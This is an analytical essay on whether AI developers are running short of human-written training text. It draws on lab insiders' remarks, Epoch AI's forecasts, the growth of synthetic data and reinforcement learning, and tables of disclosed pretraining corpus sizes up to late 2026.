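A single developer can run short of training text long before the world's supply runs out, because it can train only on text that it has found, extracted, judged good enough and decided it can use without too much legal risk. The best evidence about such shortages comes from people who ran large pretraining projects.

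OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after about two years of work. In April, three of the people who built it, including chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian, discussed the project in a company video. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them as saying that compute had been the main constraint until about GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, the team was "much more data bound" for "some aspects of the data". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which has notes on the same video, states that OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained" on its best models.

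This deserves more weight than Musk's or Raphael's remarks because the speakers were insiders who knew what data OpenAI had managed to collect and had watched the loss as the model trained on it. They also had little commercial reason to admit to a shortage. Sutskever had been an insider too, but he had left OpenAI seven months before his talk, and his new company, Safe Superintelligence, arguably stood to gain if new ideas came to matter more than scale.

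A rough calculation shows how OpenAI could have been short of data while most of the stock was still unused. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, then GPT-4.5 would need about 41 trillion tokens under the compute-optimal rule. No developer had disclosed using that many for a finished model, though Llama 4 Scout came close. Yet 41 trillion tokens is less than half of the filtered stock.

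OpenAI could also have trained on 11 trillion distinct tokens four times, with about the same benefit, if repetition works as well in very large models as in small ones. The team may therefore not have lacked ordinary web text. "Some aspects of the data" would better describe specialized material, such as advanced science or less common languages, although the remark is too vague to confirm this.

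Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3 at Google, gave a similar account. He also co-authored the Chinchilla paper, the source of the compute-optimal rule. Turck (2025), in *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, summarizes an interview with him as describing a move from an era of "infinite data" to a "data-limited regime", where choosing and measuring data matter as much as collecting huge amounts of it. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Borgeaud said 150 to 200 people were working on pretraining.

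"Data-limited" is a weaker claim than "out of data". It means a developer can no longer count on enough new text to match the compute it buys, so the quality of each token matters more. Neither company gave a token count, so their statements can't show how close either was to using the whole stock.

The disclosed training corpora count against the stronger claim that AI developers had used up all human text by the end of 2024. Four months later, Meta and Alibaba each reported a corpus of at least 30 trillion tokens. Both totals included material other than human text, but much of Meta's increase was text in languages it had barely used before.

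### Whether more text still helps

GPT-4.5 became the main evidence cited for the view that further pretraining was no longer worthwhile. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) gave enormous costs, dwindling supplies of good data and diminishing returns as joint reasons for the industry to try other approaches. These are separate problems. The loss formula, for example, predicts diminishing returns at every size, since each doubling of text reduces loss by less than the one before.

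Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". The model's cost was a problem. Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for those of the smaller GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output tokens.

The test scores suggest otherwise. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used the trend in earlier models to predict how well GPT-4.5 should do with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. It looked like poor value because developers had meanwhile found much cheaper ways to improve models. By mid-2024, models four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 performed as well or better, thanks to changes late in pretraining and afterward.

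Epoch AI made a similar argument about why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With newer methods of later training, the developer could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. A company in that position would cut back on pretraining even if it had unlimited text.

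People at the laboratories also kept reporting that pretraining worked:

- Members of the GPT-4.5 team, who had just called themselves data bound, expected scaling laws to hold for a long time. In Lockwood's transcript, one says it would be "a little foolish" to predict walls without a reason.
- Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, described loss as falling predictably with more compute, data and parameters, according to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, a summary of a 2025 interview.
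- Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any Google had seen, with "no walls in sight". The investor Tunguz called it the strongest evidence in about a year that scaling up pretraining still worked.

Companies have an interest in saying this, and their statements don't specify how much of the improvement came from more text. According to gdymind's notes, Dean attributed Gemini 3's progress to many small ideas, each giving a gain of perhaps 3% to 8%. A member of the GPT-4.5 team expected gains in data efficiency to accumulate similarly, "10% here, 20% there". Four gains of 20% would make a corpus as useful as one about twice its size, so pretraining could keep improving for some time on a fixed amount of text. But one member of the team also said that there was a limit to how deep an insight current designs could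 draw from their data, and that people learn from far less.

The Decoder reports that in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that was giving way to an "age of research", partly because pretraining data is finite. He still thought that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, though not a transformative one. His position is therefore closer to the laboratories' than the phrase "peak data" suggests, and few others who say that data is running out argue that more of it would be useless.

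### The reply that only public data is short

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for using private data without exposing it, answered Sutskever and Musk by name in *No, AI hasn't run out of data* (2025). It accepts that developers have taken the easy gains from the public web, and gives the lack of further web data as one reason companies have turned from ever-larger models to products. But it points out that hospitals, companies, governments and individuals hold far more data than the web contains. OpenMined estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, and that over 180 zettabytes (180 × 10^21 bytes) remain.

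That percentage is not very informative about text. Villalobos and colleagues put the indexed web at 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, which comes to less than 2 × 10^15 bytes, or about a hundred-millionth of OpenMined's total. A developer that had trained on every one of those pages would still have used far less than 0.01% of all data. Most stored data is presumably video, images, logs and copies, and a terabyte of security footage can't replace a terabyte of books for training a language model.

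OpenMined's examples are more persuasive than its percentage. It reports that ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If these averaged 20 words, they would total about 23 trillion tokens a year, more than Llama 3's training corpus. But only OpenAI holds those messages, and many of them must be near-duplicates. Publishers have also begun to block the programs that collect text for AI, so a developer's usable supply could shrink while the web keeps growing.

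Lambert had drawn a similar distinction in *We aren't running out of training data*, arguing that the shortage was of open data and that licensing deals and synthetic text were other sources. Both replies are compatible with Epoch's forecasts, which cover public text. Adding private text would delay the forecast dates by only about a year and a half.

Asked at NeurIPS whether pretraining data was running out, Dean replied "I don't quite buy it" and said that Google had trained Gemini on only part of the video it had. He repeated the argument in a 2026 interview with Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, host of the video series Two Minute Papers. digifella's notes on the interview, *Jeff Dean on AI’s Future* (2026), list video, synthetic data and more efficient use of existing data as his reasons. Another summary, Summify's *What Happens After A 1,000,000x AI Compute Leap?*, reports that Dean also suggests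 training on the same data more times, and describes public text as already extensively used.

Dean and Borgeaud, who both work for Google, do not necessarily disagree, because fresh text can be scarce enough to shape daily decisions while video is plentiful. It is less clear whether video can replace text, and Dean's remarks include no measurement of how much a language model learns from video.

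### Expert reports in 2026

*大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The large-model race enters its second half"; Yao, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts. The report names compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress and warns that high-quality language data is finite, so a shortage may constrain future development. This is a cautious claim about a risk, and nothing in the disclosed record contradicts it.

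A panel convened by Stanford University made a stronger claim on 10 November 2026. It found that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now short of new, high-quality data, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel also considered the compute for frontier models too expensive, and expected progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) appoints a group of experts every five years to assess the field, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member 2026 panel.

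Developers' public disclosures neither confirm nor refute the panel's claim about data. No developer had disclosed a corpus of 100 trillion distinct tokens of human text by then, so there was no public evidence that the total supply had run out. But the best new material can be scarce while ordinary text remains, as remarks by Borgeaud and the GPT-4.5 team suggest. The panel also names cost as a limit, so a slowdown in scaling alone would not show that data was the cause.

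### How press coverage merges the two forecasts

Writers kept repeating Epoch's 2022 forecast after the evidence no longer supported it. In 2024, The Information reported that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, predicted that high-quality language data would run out "sometime this year". This fairly reflected the 2022 paper's median dates. Epoch published a revised forecast that June under the same title, and writers have since combined the two.

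An article of 10 August 2026 by the Chinese technology site ifanr shows how this happens. ifanr's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI is eating up the internet, and we're running out of things to feed it", attributes its dates only to unnamed estimates. Two consecutive sentences contain three claims:

| Claim in the article | Apparent origin | What Epoch forecast |
|---|---|---|
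| Training will exhaust public human text between 2026 and 2032 | 2024 forecast | An 80% interval with a median of 2028, if trends continue |
| High-quality language data may run out as early as 2026 | 2022 forecast | "Likely before 2026", for a stock of about 9 trillion words |
| That is two years before public text as a whole | The 2024 median of 2028, minus 2026 | No such comparison |

Neither forecast contains the two-year gap. In the 2022 paper, the median dates for high-quality and low-quality text were about 8 or 16 years apart, depending on the projection. The 2024 paper has no separate date for high-quality text.

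The article presents an old prediction as a current warning, so someone reading it in August 2026 would conclude that high-quality text was about to run out. By the 2022 paper's measure, developers had passed that point in the spring of 2024 and then doubled their corpora. An accurate version would give only the 2026 to 2032 window, or add that Epoch had already replaced the earlier forecast.

Yao makes a subtler mistake by writing that Epoch AI expects "high-quality" public text to be nearly exhausted between 2026 and 2032. The adjective is defensible, since the 2024 estimate excludes most web text as too poor to use, but this text could be confused with the 2022 "high-quality" category, which was only about 11 trillion tokens, compared with an effective stock of 300 trillion. Yao also describes GPT-4's training data, on the order of trillions of tokens, as nearly equal to all the knowledge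 ever written down. Even at 13 trillion tokens, the amount that the compute-optimal rule implies, it would be less than 3% of the text on the indexed web.

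## 2024 to 2026: developers turn to synthetic data and reinforcement learning

When Villalobos and colleagues made their first forecast in 2022, the prospects for training on text written by models were still uncertain. By November 2026, such text made up almost half of the pretraining corpus of K2-Horizon, a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists about 10 trillion synthetic tokens out of 22 trillion. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and needs little human text. If these methods can keep models improving, it may no longer matter when human text runs out.

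### How models write pretraining text

Models produced most of the synthetic text for Arcee AI's Trinity Large by rewriting web pages, taking the facts from each page and putting them in new words. The data company DatologyAI chose good pages and had models turn them into questions and answers, make their tone more instructive or reorganize them to pack in more information. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, this produced about 6.5 trillion tokens, and similar methods added a trillion tokens in other languages and 800 billion tokens of code.

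A model that rewrites a long page in a single step may leave things out. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes splitting the page into pieces, rewriting them in order with the earlier ones as context, and joining the results. Moonshot then checks that each rewrite means the same as its source.

Models can also write new teaching material, using a source document only as a starting point. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned mainly from synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the French company PleIAs. The Russian search company Yandex generates 19 texts from each mathematical page it selects, including a school word problem, a debate, lecture notes and a mock research paper. This produced 115 billion tokens, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026),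 Yandex's report on an 80-billion-parameter model. The company used about a tenth of its 177-billion-token collection of mathematical pages, so each source token yielded six or seven new ones.

For mathematics and programming, models can write out solutions step by step, often to problems that other models have invented. The K2 team generated reasoning for 250 million math problems and 259 million programming tasks. It left most of the answers unchecked, although a computer could have checked many of them. The team argued that each token in a document is a separate lesson, so a mistake such as 2 + 2 = 5 spoils only one. That argument is weaker for long solutions, where every later step may build on the mistake. *It's All Training* lists unchecked errors among the main risks of text from other models.

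### How much of the training text is synthetic

| Model | Year | Corpus, trillion tokens | Synthetic, trillion tokens | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | "Trillions" | Undisclosed |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 20 | More than 8 | More than 40% |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 22 | About 10 | About 45% |

Both 2026 corpora contain about 12 trillion non-synthetic tokens, compared with 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's entire corpus two years earlier. They are larger than Llama 3's corpus only because they include model-written text. Other developers used less model-written text. Rewritten text made up 5–10% of the tokens in the additional pretraining of the model that Yandex released in 2025.

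A developer may use a large share of synthetic data without having run short of human text. Moonshot cited the limited supply of good human data as a reason for rewriting it. The K2 team instead aimed to add material that the web largely lacks, such as explicit reasoning, planning and the weighing of alternatives. It would have had a reason to generate that text even with unlimited ordinary web pages.

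Synthetic text takes compute to generate, but the amount can be modest. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so a generator as large as the model in training adds a third to the compute used per token. Smaller generators may be enough. BeyondWeb, an earlier study of rewriting that *It's All Training* cites, found diminishing returns from generators with more than about 3 billion parameters. A generator of that size would add about 4% per token to the compute used to train the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses 23.6 billion parameters at a time.

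### Rewritten text compared with repeated text

The 2024 forecast already allowed for repetition, so rewriting changes the outlook only if it gets more use out of human text than repetition does. Moonshot compared rewriting with repetition by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and testing it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
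|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

If the rewrites were about as long as the originals, the model processed a similar number of tokens each time. A single rewrite produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, and nine more produced the rest. The test covers only factual recall. Moonshot was cautious about going further, rewriting no large collection more than twice and naming factual accuracy, invented content and scale as remaining problems.

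Yandex ran a similar test with encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal exam. All the models had access to the same facts, so any difference in exam scores came from how well each model learned them.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers only | +0.1 points |
| Rewrites only | +2.3 points |
| Repeated pages with questions and answers | +3.2 points |
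| Repeated pages with rewrites | +4.6 points |
| All three | +6.9 points |

The best mix kept the human originals. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the gains were hard to reproduce at larger scale. Several methods that had worked in small tests made no statistically significant difference in larger ones. Longer training runs sometimes scored lower on factual tests than short ones. Yandex attributed this to dilution, because each useful fact came up less often in training on a bigger corpus. More passes did not solve the problem. Yandex then extended rewriting to about 30% of its factual web pages, which added about 3 points on a harder factual test in a short run.

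Rewritten text has less of an advantage over pages that the model has not yet seen. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared real web pages with questions and answers that a model had written from those pages. The researchers trained copies of one pretrained model on another 10 billion tokens of real text, synthetic text or a mixture. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 37.3% to 44.0% with real text, 44.1% with synthetic text and 43.9% with the mixture. The researchers chose real text because it did slightly better on exam knowledge and school mathematics.

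Together, these results suggest that training on a rewritten page helps a model about as much as training on a new page, and more than repeating a page it has already seen. If that holds for the largest models, rewriting could extend the stock of text beyond the fivefold limit that Villalobos and colleagues placed on repetition. None of the three experiments shows where the benefit ends.

### Where synthetic text helps and where it harms

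PleIAs trained models on synthetic text alone. It started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles (about 80 million tokens) and had models write almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, mostly based on those articles. It then trained three 600-million-parameter models of the same design on about 155 billion tokens each. One was trained on the synthetic corpus, one on about 17 passes over English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs. The two models trained on human text could not answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format, so PleIAs briefly trained them further.

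The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. Only a little of the lead came from explicit reasoning in the training text. When PleIAs removed it, the multiple-choice score barely changed and the open-ended score fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. PleIAs's models did worse than other developers' small models on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, which the company attributes to its narrow choice of sources.

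The models that wrote the corpus had learned from far more human text than the small models were trained on, and passed on part of what they had learned, so this experiment does not show that models can do without human text. The comparison also gives each small model the same training compute but does not count the compute used to write the synthetic corpus.

Synthetic text can be especially useful in a specialized field. In one experiment, adding synthetic legal material to the pretraining of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

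Repetitive synthetic text, however, can teach a model unwanted patterns. Yandex added question-and-answer pairs from a search assistant to a model's training data. The assistant's answers about people's ages also gave their dates of birth and death. After training, a single example that mentioned Pushkin's year of birth led the model to give years of birth when asked the ages of other dead writers. For the poet Lermontov, who died at 26, it answered "1814". Yandex then rewrote the training answers in varied styles and contexts, and the problem disappeared in the examples it tested.

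### Whether models degrade on their own output

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse, a loss of variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in a thousand contains an unusual expression, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the expression. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and neither could any later model in the chain. Over many generations, rare facts and styles would disappear.

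Unlike in this chain, developers now keep a large amount of human text in the corpus and base much of the synthetic text on human documents, which brings rare material back in. *It's All Training* cites earlier research as evidence that grounding synthetic text in real sources and varying the tasks reduce the risk.

Even so, developers have to work to keep synthetic text varied. When PleIAs gave a single large model a rotating set of instructions, the model's questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. The K2 team calls diversity the main constraint on its synthetic data. It builds prompts by combining independent attributes, with 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone, and draws on an index of 994 million web documents. The team checks for repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. The final synthetic text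 compressed much like natural web text and code. This test detects repeated wording better than repeated ideas, because a model can express the same idea in many ways.

A model's outputs can also become less varied during RL. When the K2 team used its mathematics recipe on its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, the outputs became too uniform, and the team had to alternate mathematics with programming.

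Text from unknown models is harder to control. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated text out of the web data for its V4 models, even though it relies heavily on its own models' output later in training.

K2-Horizon was trained on a corpus that is almost half synthetic and still competes with the best open models of its size, which is evidence against the most severe version of the worry. But this is a single generation of models, and the losses described in the theory build up over many. A slow loss of rare knowledge would also be hard to detect with standard tests, which mostly cover well-known subjects.

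### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Pretraining teaches a model to continue existing text. RL instead rewards it for results:

1. A developer collects tasks with answers that a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each task, often with long reasoning before the answer.
3. A verifier marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
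4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If a model gets four of 16 attempts at a problem right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization, a method that DeepSeek uses, adjusts the model according to how far each attempt's reward is from that average. A right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

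The same cycle works for longer tasks. The K2 team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the versions into one model.

RL needs little human text because people supply only the tasks and a way to check the answers, and the model generates the rest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of human-written tokens and generated trillions. With 20 million human-written tokens and 2 trillion generated ones, for example, the ratio would be 100,000 generated tokens to each human-written one.

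Those trillions are not equivalent to trillions of tokens of new human text. In pretraining, each token of text gives the model a separate prediction target, while in the simplest form of RL, an attempt of 10,000 tokens receives a single mark, right or wrong. The mark may be very useful because it rewards solving the problem rather than merely producing text that resembles a solution, but it carries little information about anything outside the task.

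Models can also pass on what they learn through RL. The Decoder reports that for V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models improved more by learning from stronger models than through RL, and did so with less compute.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

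Public figures for RL's share of training compute are scarce, but the largest K2-Horizon model allows a rough estimate. Pretraining used most of its compute. The final fine-tuning took 8.6 days and covered 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the 15.1 trillion in pretraining. RL took 4.7 days, so at the same compute per day it would have used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The five specialist versions trained in parallel, so if each had as many chips as the fine-tuning did, the figure could be as high as 6%.

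That estimate may not apply to commercial laboratories, which have more to gain from expensive RL. In 2025, Epoch AI expected compute to shift toward reasoning training. Generating attempts, running the environments and judging the results all take compute, so RL replaces some of the demand for text with demand for chips.

### The case that running out no longer matters

The main argument that the forecasts are moot is that models kept improving after the largest disclosed corpora stopped growing in 2025. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) observed that models were nearing the maximum scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. Benaich also cited an internal Anthropic index showing that the company's model Claude led 26% of the measured work on developing new models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Researchers still set the tasks and supervised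 the work.

Yandex's models allow a closer comparison because the company disclosed how much text it used. For its 2025 model, it took Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and trained it on several trillion more. Yandex trained its 2026 model from scratch, using 17.5 trillion tokens for general pretraining. That model has about a third as many parameters as the 2025 one.

| Test | 2025 model | 2026 model |
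|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 15.4% | 50.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| HardMultiQA (facts, in Russian) | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, in English) | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| TriviaQA (facts, in English) | 84.0% | 79.0% |

The newer model was trained on less than half as much text but was far better at mathematics and programming. Both models were tested before reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from pretraining, including a final stage with worked reasoning and examples of tool use. For these skills, the choice of text mattered more than the amount.

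### The case that it still matters

In the same table, the newer model improved little or did worse on factual tests and general exams, which suggests that human text remains hard to replace in those areas. The model's smaller size probably explains part of this, since a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. But K2-Horizon, which is not unusually small, shows a similar pattern. Before its final training stages, its largest version scored higher than four comparable open models on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition (92.5%) but lower than all four on MMLU's broad exam questions (89.5%).

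Rewriting a document can help a model learn the facts in it, but it can't add facts that were in neither the document nor the rewriting model. Yandex found that its corpus lacked many useful pages written by humans. It took questions from its factual tests, searched the web for pages that helped answer them, and checked whether its corpus contained those pages. The corpus contained 35% of them. Yandex had filtered out another 24% and had never collected the remaining 41%. More human text would therefore have helped, but the obstacle was collecting and selecting it, not a shortage of text on the web.

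RL also depends on what a model has already learned, because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successful attempts to learn from. Epoch AI raises the concern that models generate only data that reflects what they have learned, which may put some important abilities out of reach, but it adds that other sources, such as feedback from an environment, can go beyond this. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that additional pretraining on code improved a coding model's later RL results. Yandex similarly found that examples of reasoning were not enough to produce a capable agent, and that adding examples of tool use to pretraining improved the results of later fine-tuning and RL. These findings show that RL needs good pretraining, but they do not show that it needs ever more human text, since much of the added material was synthetic.

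The strongest models' training corpora are undisclosed and may have grown as the models improved. If so, some of the improvement came from additional human text. The evidence that progress can continue on a fixed amount of text is therefore strongest for well-documented models like Yandex's, which are not the most capable.

No disclosed corpus has come close to the 2024 estimate of the stock of human text, so it is also too early to observe the effect of using all of it. Models have improved rapidly while most of that text remains unused, which shows that developers have other ways to improve them, but not how developers would fare once no more text was available. The evidence that the date when text runs out will not matter is already strong for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check answers and models can generate nearly unlimited practice problems. It is much weaker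 for broad knowledge, less common languages and judgments that no program can verify.

Villalobos and colleagues had named synthetic data as a likely way around the limit, so its success does not refute the forecasts. It does cast doubt on their assumption that corpora of human text would keep growing at the old rate. A developer who gains more from rewriting and RL than from additional web pages has less reason to collect the rest of the web. If enough developers collect less of it for that reason, their corpora may still be smaller than the stock of human text in 2032.

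## Mid-2025 to late 2026: growth in disclosed corpora slows

In April 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5, which it had trained on 48 trillion tokens. That is a third more than the 36 trillion Alibaba had reported for Qwen3 a year earlier, but MiMo-V2.5 also handles images and audio, and Xiaomi's figure appears to cover all of the model's training. Among models trained mainly on text, the largest known total since Qwen3 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion. At the 2024 forecast's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training totals would have risen from Qwen3's 36 trillion to 86 trillion by April 2026.

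The slowdown is visible only among developers who publish their totals. These developers train with far less compute than the leading laboratories, whose corpora could be several times larger.

### Totals published since Qwen3

Epoch AI's table of models ends in August 2025 with GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained on 23 trillion tokens. Zhipu's next report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 28.5 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion for the smaller V4 model, Flash, and 33 trillion for the larger, Pro. Xiaomi's announcement of MiMo-V2.5 gives 48 trillion, while its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* page gives 27 trillion for that larger model. ProPakistani (2026) covered both Xiaomi models in late April.

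Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier K2 model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). NVIDIA (2026) reports 20 trillion text tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two South Korean models used less, according to *Motif 3* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Release | Trillion tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
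| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | About 30, including images |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 48, probably including images and audio |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 20 |
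| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | 12.5 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8 |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | Mohamed bin Zayed University | November 2026 | 17 |

Several of these developers were still expanding their corpora quickly. DeepSeek's grew 2.2-fold in the 16 months after V3, or about 1.8-fold a year, and Zhipu's grew by a quarter in six months. But they were catching up with the size Meta and Alibaba had reached in April 2025, so the largest text corpus barely changed.

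Tokenizers differ enough to affect the ranking. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. A difference of that size would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion to about 40 trillion, above Qwen3.

Xiaomi's figure of 48 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2.5 is the hardest to compare with a stock of text. Xiaomi first trained the model on text, then connected separate image and audio encoders. If the text stage used 27 trillion tokens, as MiMo-V2.5-Pro's training did, the other 21 trillion would be mostly images, audio and the text that goes with them. If all 21 trillion came from images, the conversion used for Llama 4 would make them equivalent to about 2 trillion text tokens, and the whole corpus to about 29 trillion. The actual split could be very different,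 so it is unclear whether MiMo-V2.5 holds the record for text.

### Behind the 2024 trajectory

The forecast's projection from past trends reaches 58 trillion tokens in 2026, with a range of 36 to 90 trillion based on the 95% interval for the growth rate. Xiaomi's total is within that range but below the middle. DeepSeek's is just below the range, as Qwen3's older total would be.

The shortfall had grown by the end of the year. If the projection starts in June 2024, it reaches 52 trillion tokens in April 2026 and almost 90 trillion in December. A developer on trend in December would have had nearly twice Xiaomi's total and 2.7 times DeepSeek's.

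The slowdown is less abrupt when measured over two years. The largest disclosed corpus grew by about 1.8-fold a year, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to MiMo-V2.5's 48 trillion. If Qwen3 is taken as the latest record for text, growth averaged about 1.5-fold a year, all of it in the first 12 months. The 2022 paper's rate of 1.7-fold a year lies between the two.

### What the leading laboratories may have used

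OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of their training corpora, and neither do some developers who release their models' weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on pretraining data for that French model, which anyone can download. Companies that describe their data may still leave out the amount. Amazon lists licensing, web crawling, synthetic generation and human writing as sources for its Nova models in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, but gives no quantities.

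Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may have used more text than any other model in the table. SemiAnalysis' specifications page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, but doesn't list the number of training tokens. That number would be about 43 trillion at K2's ratio of 15.5 tokens per parameter, or about 50 trillion at K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters.

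Compute gives a rough estimate of how much text the largest training runs used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times as much. How much text a run of that size could use depends on how heavily the developer overtrains the model. The figures in the table are calculated as if xAI spent all of the compute on pretraining.

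| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal rule) | 2 trillion | 41 |
| 100 (fivefold overtraining) | 900 billion | 91 |
| 673 (as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 350 billion | 237 |

The compute-optimal figure of 41 trillion tokens is close to what developers have disclosed, but it implies a model with 2 trillion active parameters, which would be very expensive to run. A company with many customers would have good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. However, some of Grok 4's compute went to RL, and if that was half, the three totals fall to 29, 65 and 168 trillion.

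The effective stock was about 315 trillion tokens in 2025. A laboratory with xAI's compute could have processed between a tenth and three-quarters of that in a single run. With twice the compute and DeepSeek's ratio, it would have processed 335 trillion tokens, enough to use the whole stock. There is no public evidence that any laboratory did this, but the disclosed totals do not rule it out.

### The 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b

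OpenAI appears to be much closer to the limit, based on one entry in Epoch AI's table. The entry lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025. That is more than four times Qwen3's total and about 1.5 times Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of the usable text on the indexed web, before counting repeated use.

OpenAI did not publish that figure, and the entry was probably calculated from an estimate of compute. The table lists 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the model, which has about 5.1 billion active parameters. Dividing the compute by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the entry. The same calculation for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, gives 25 trillion tokens, compared with 23 trillion in the table.

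This method is reasonable when nearly all the compute goes to pretraining. For a reasoning model like gpt-oss-120b, it overestimates the amount of pretraining text because it counts the compute spent on RL as pretraining. Estimating compute from chip time adds another error if the chips ran less efficiently than assumed.

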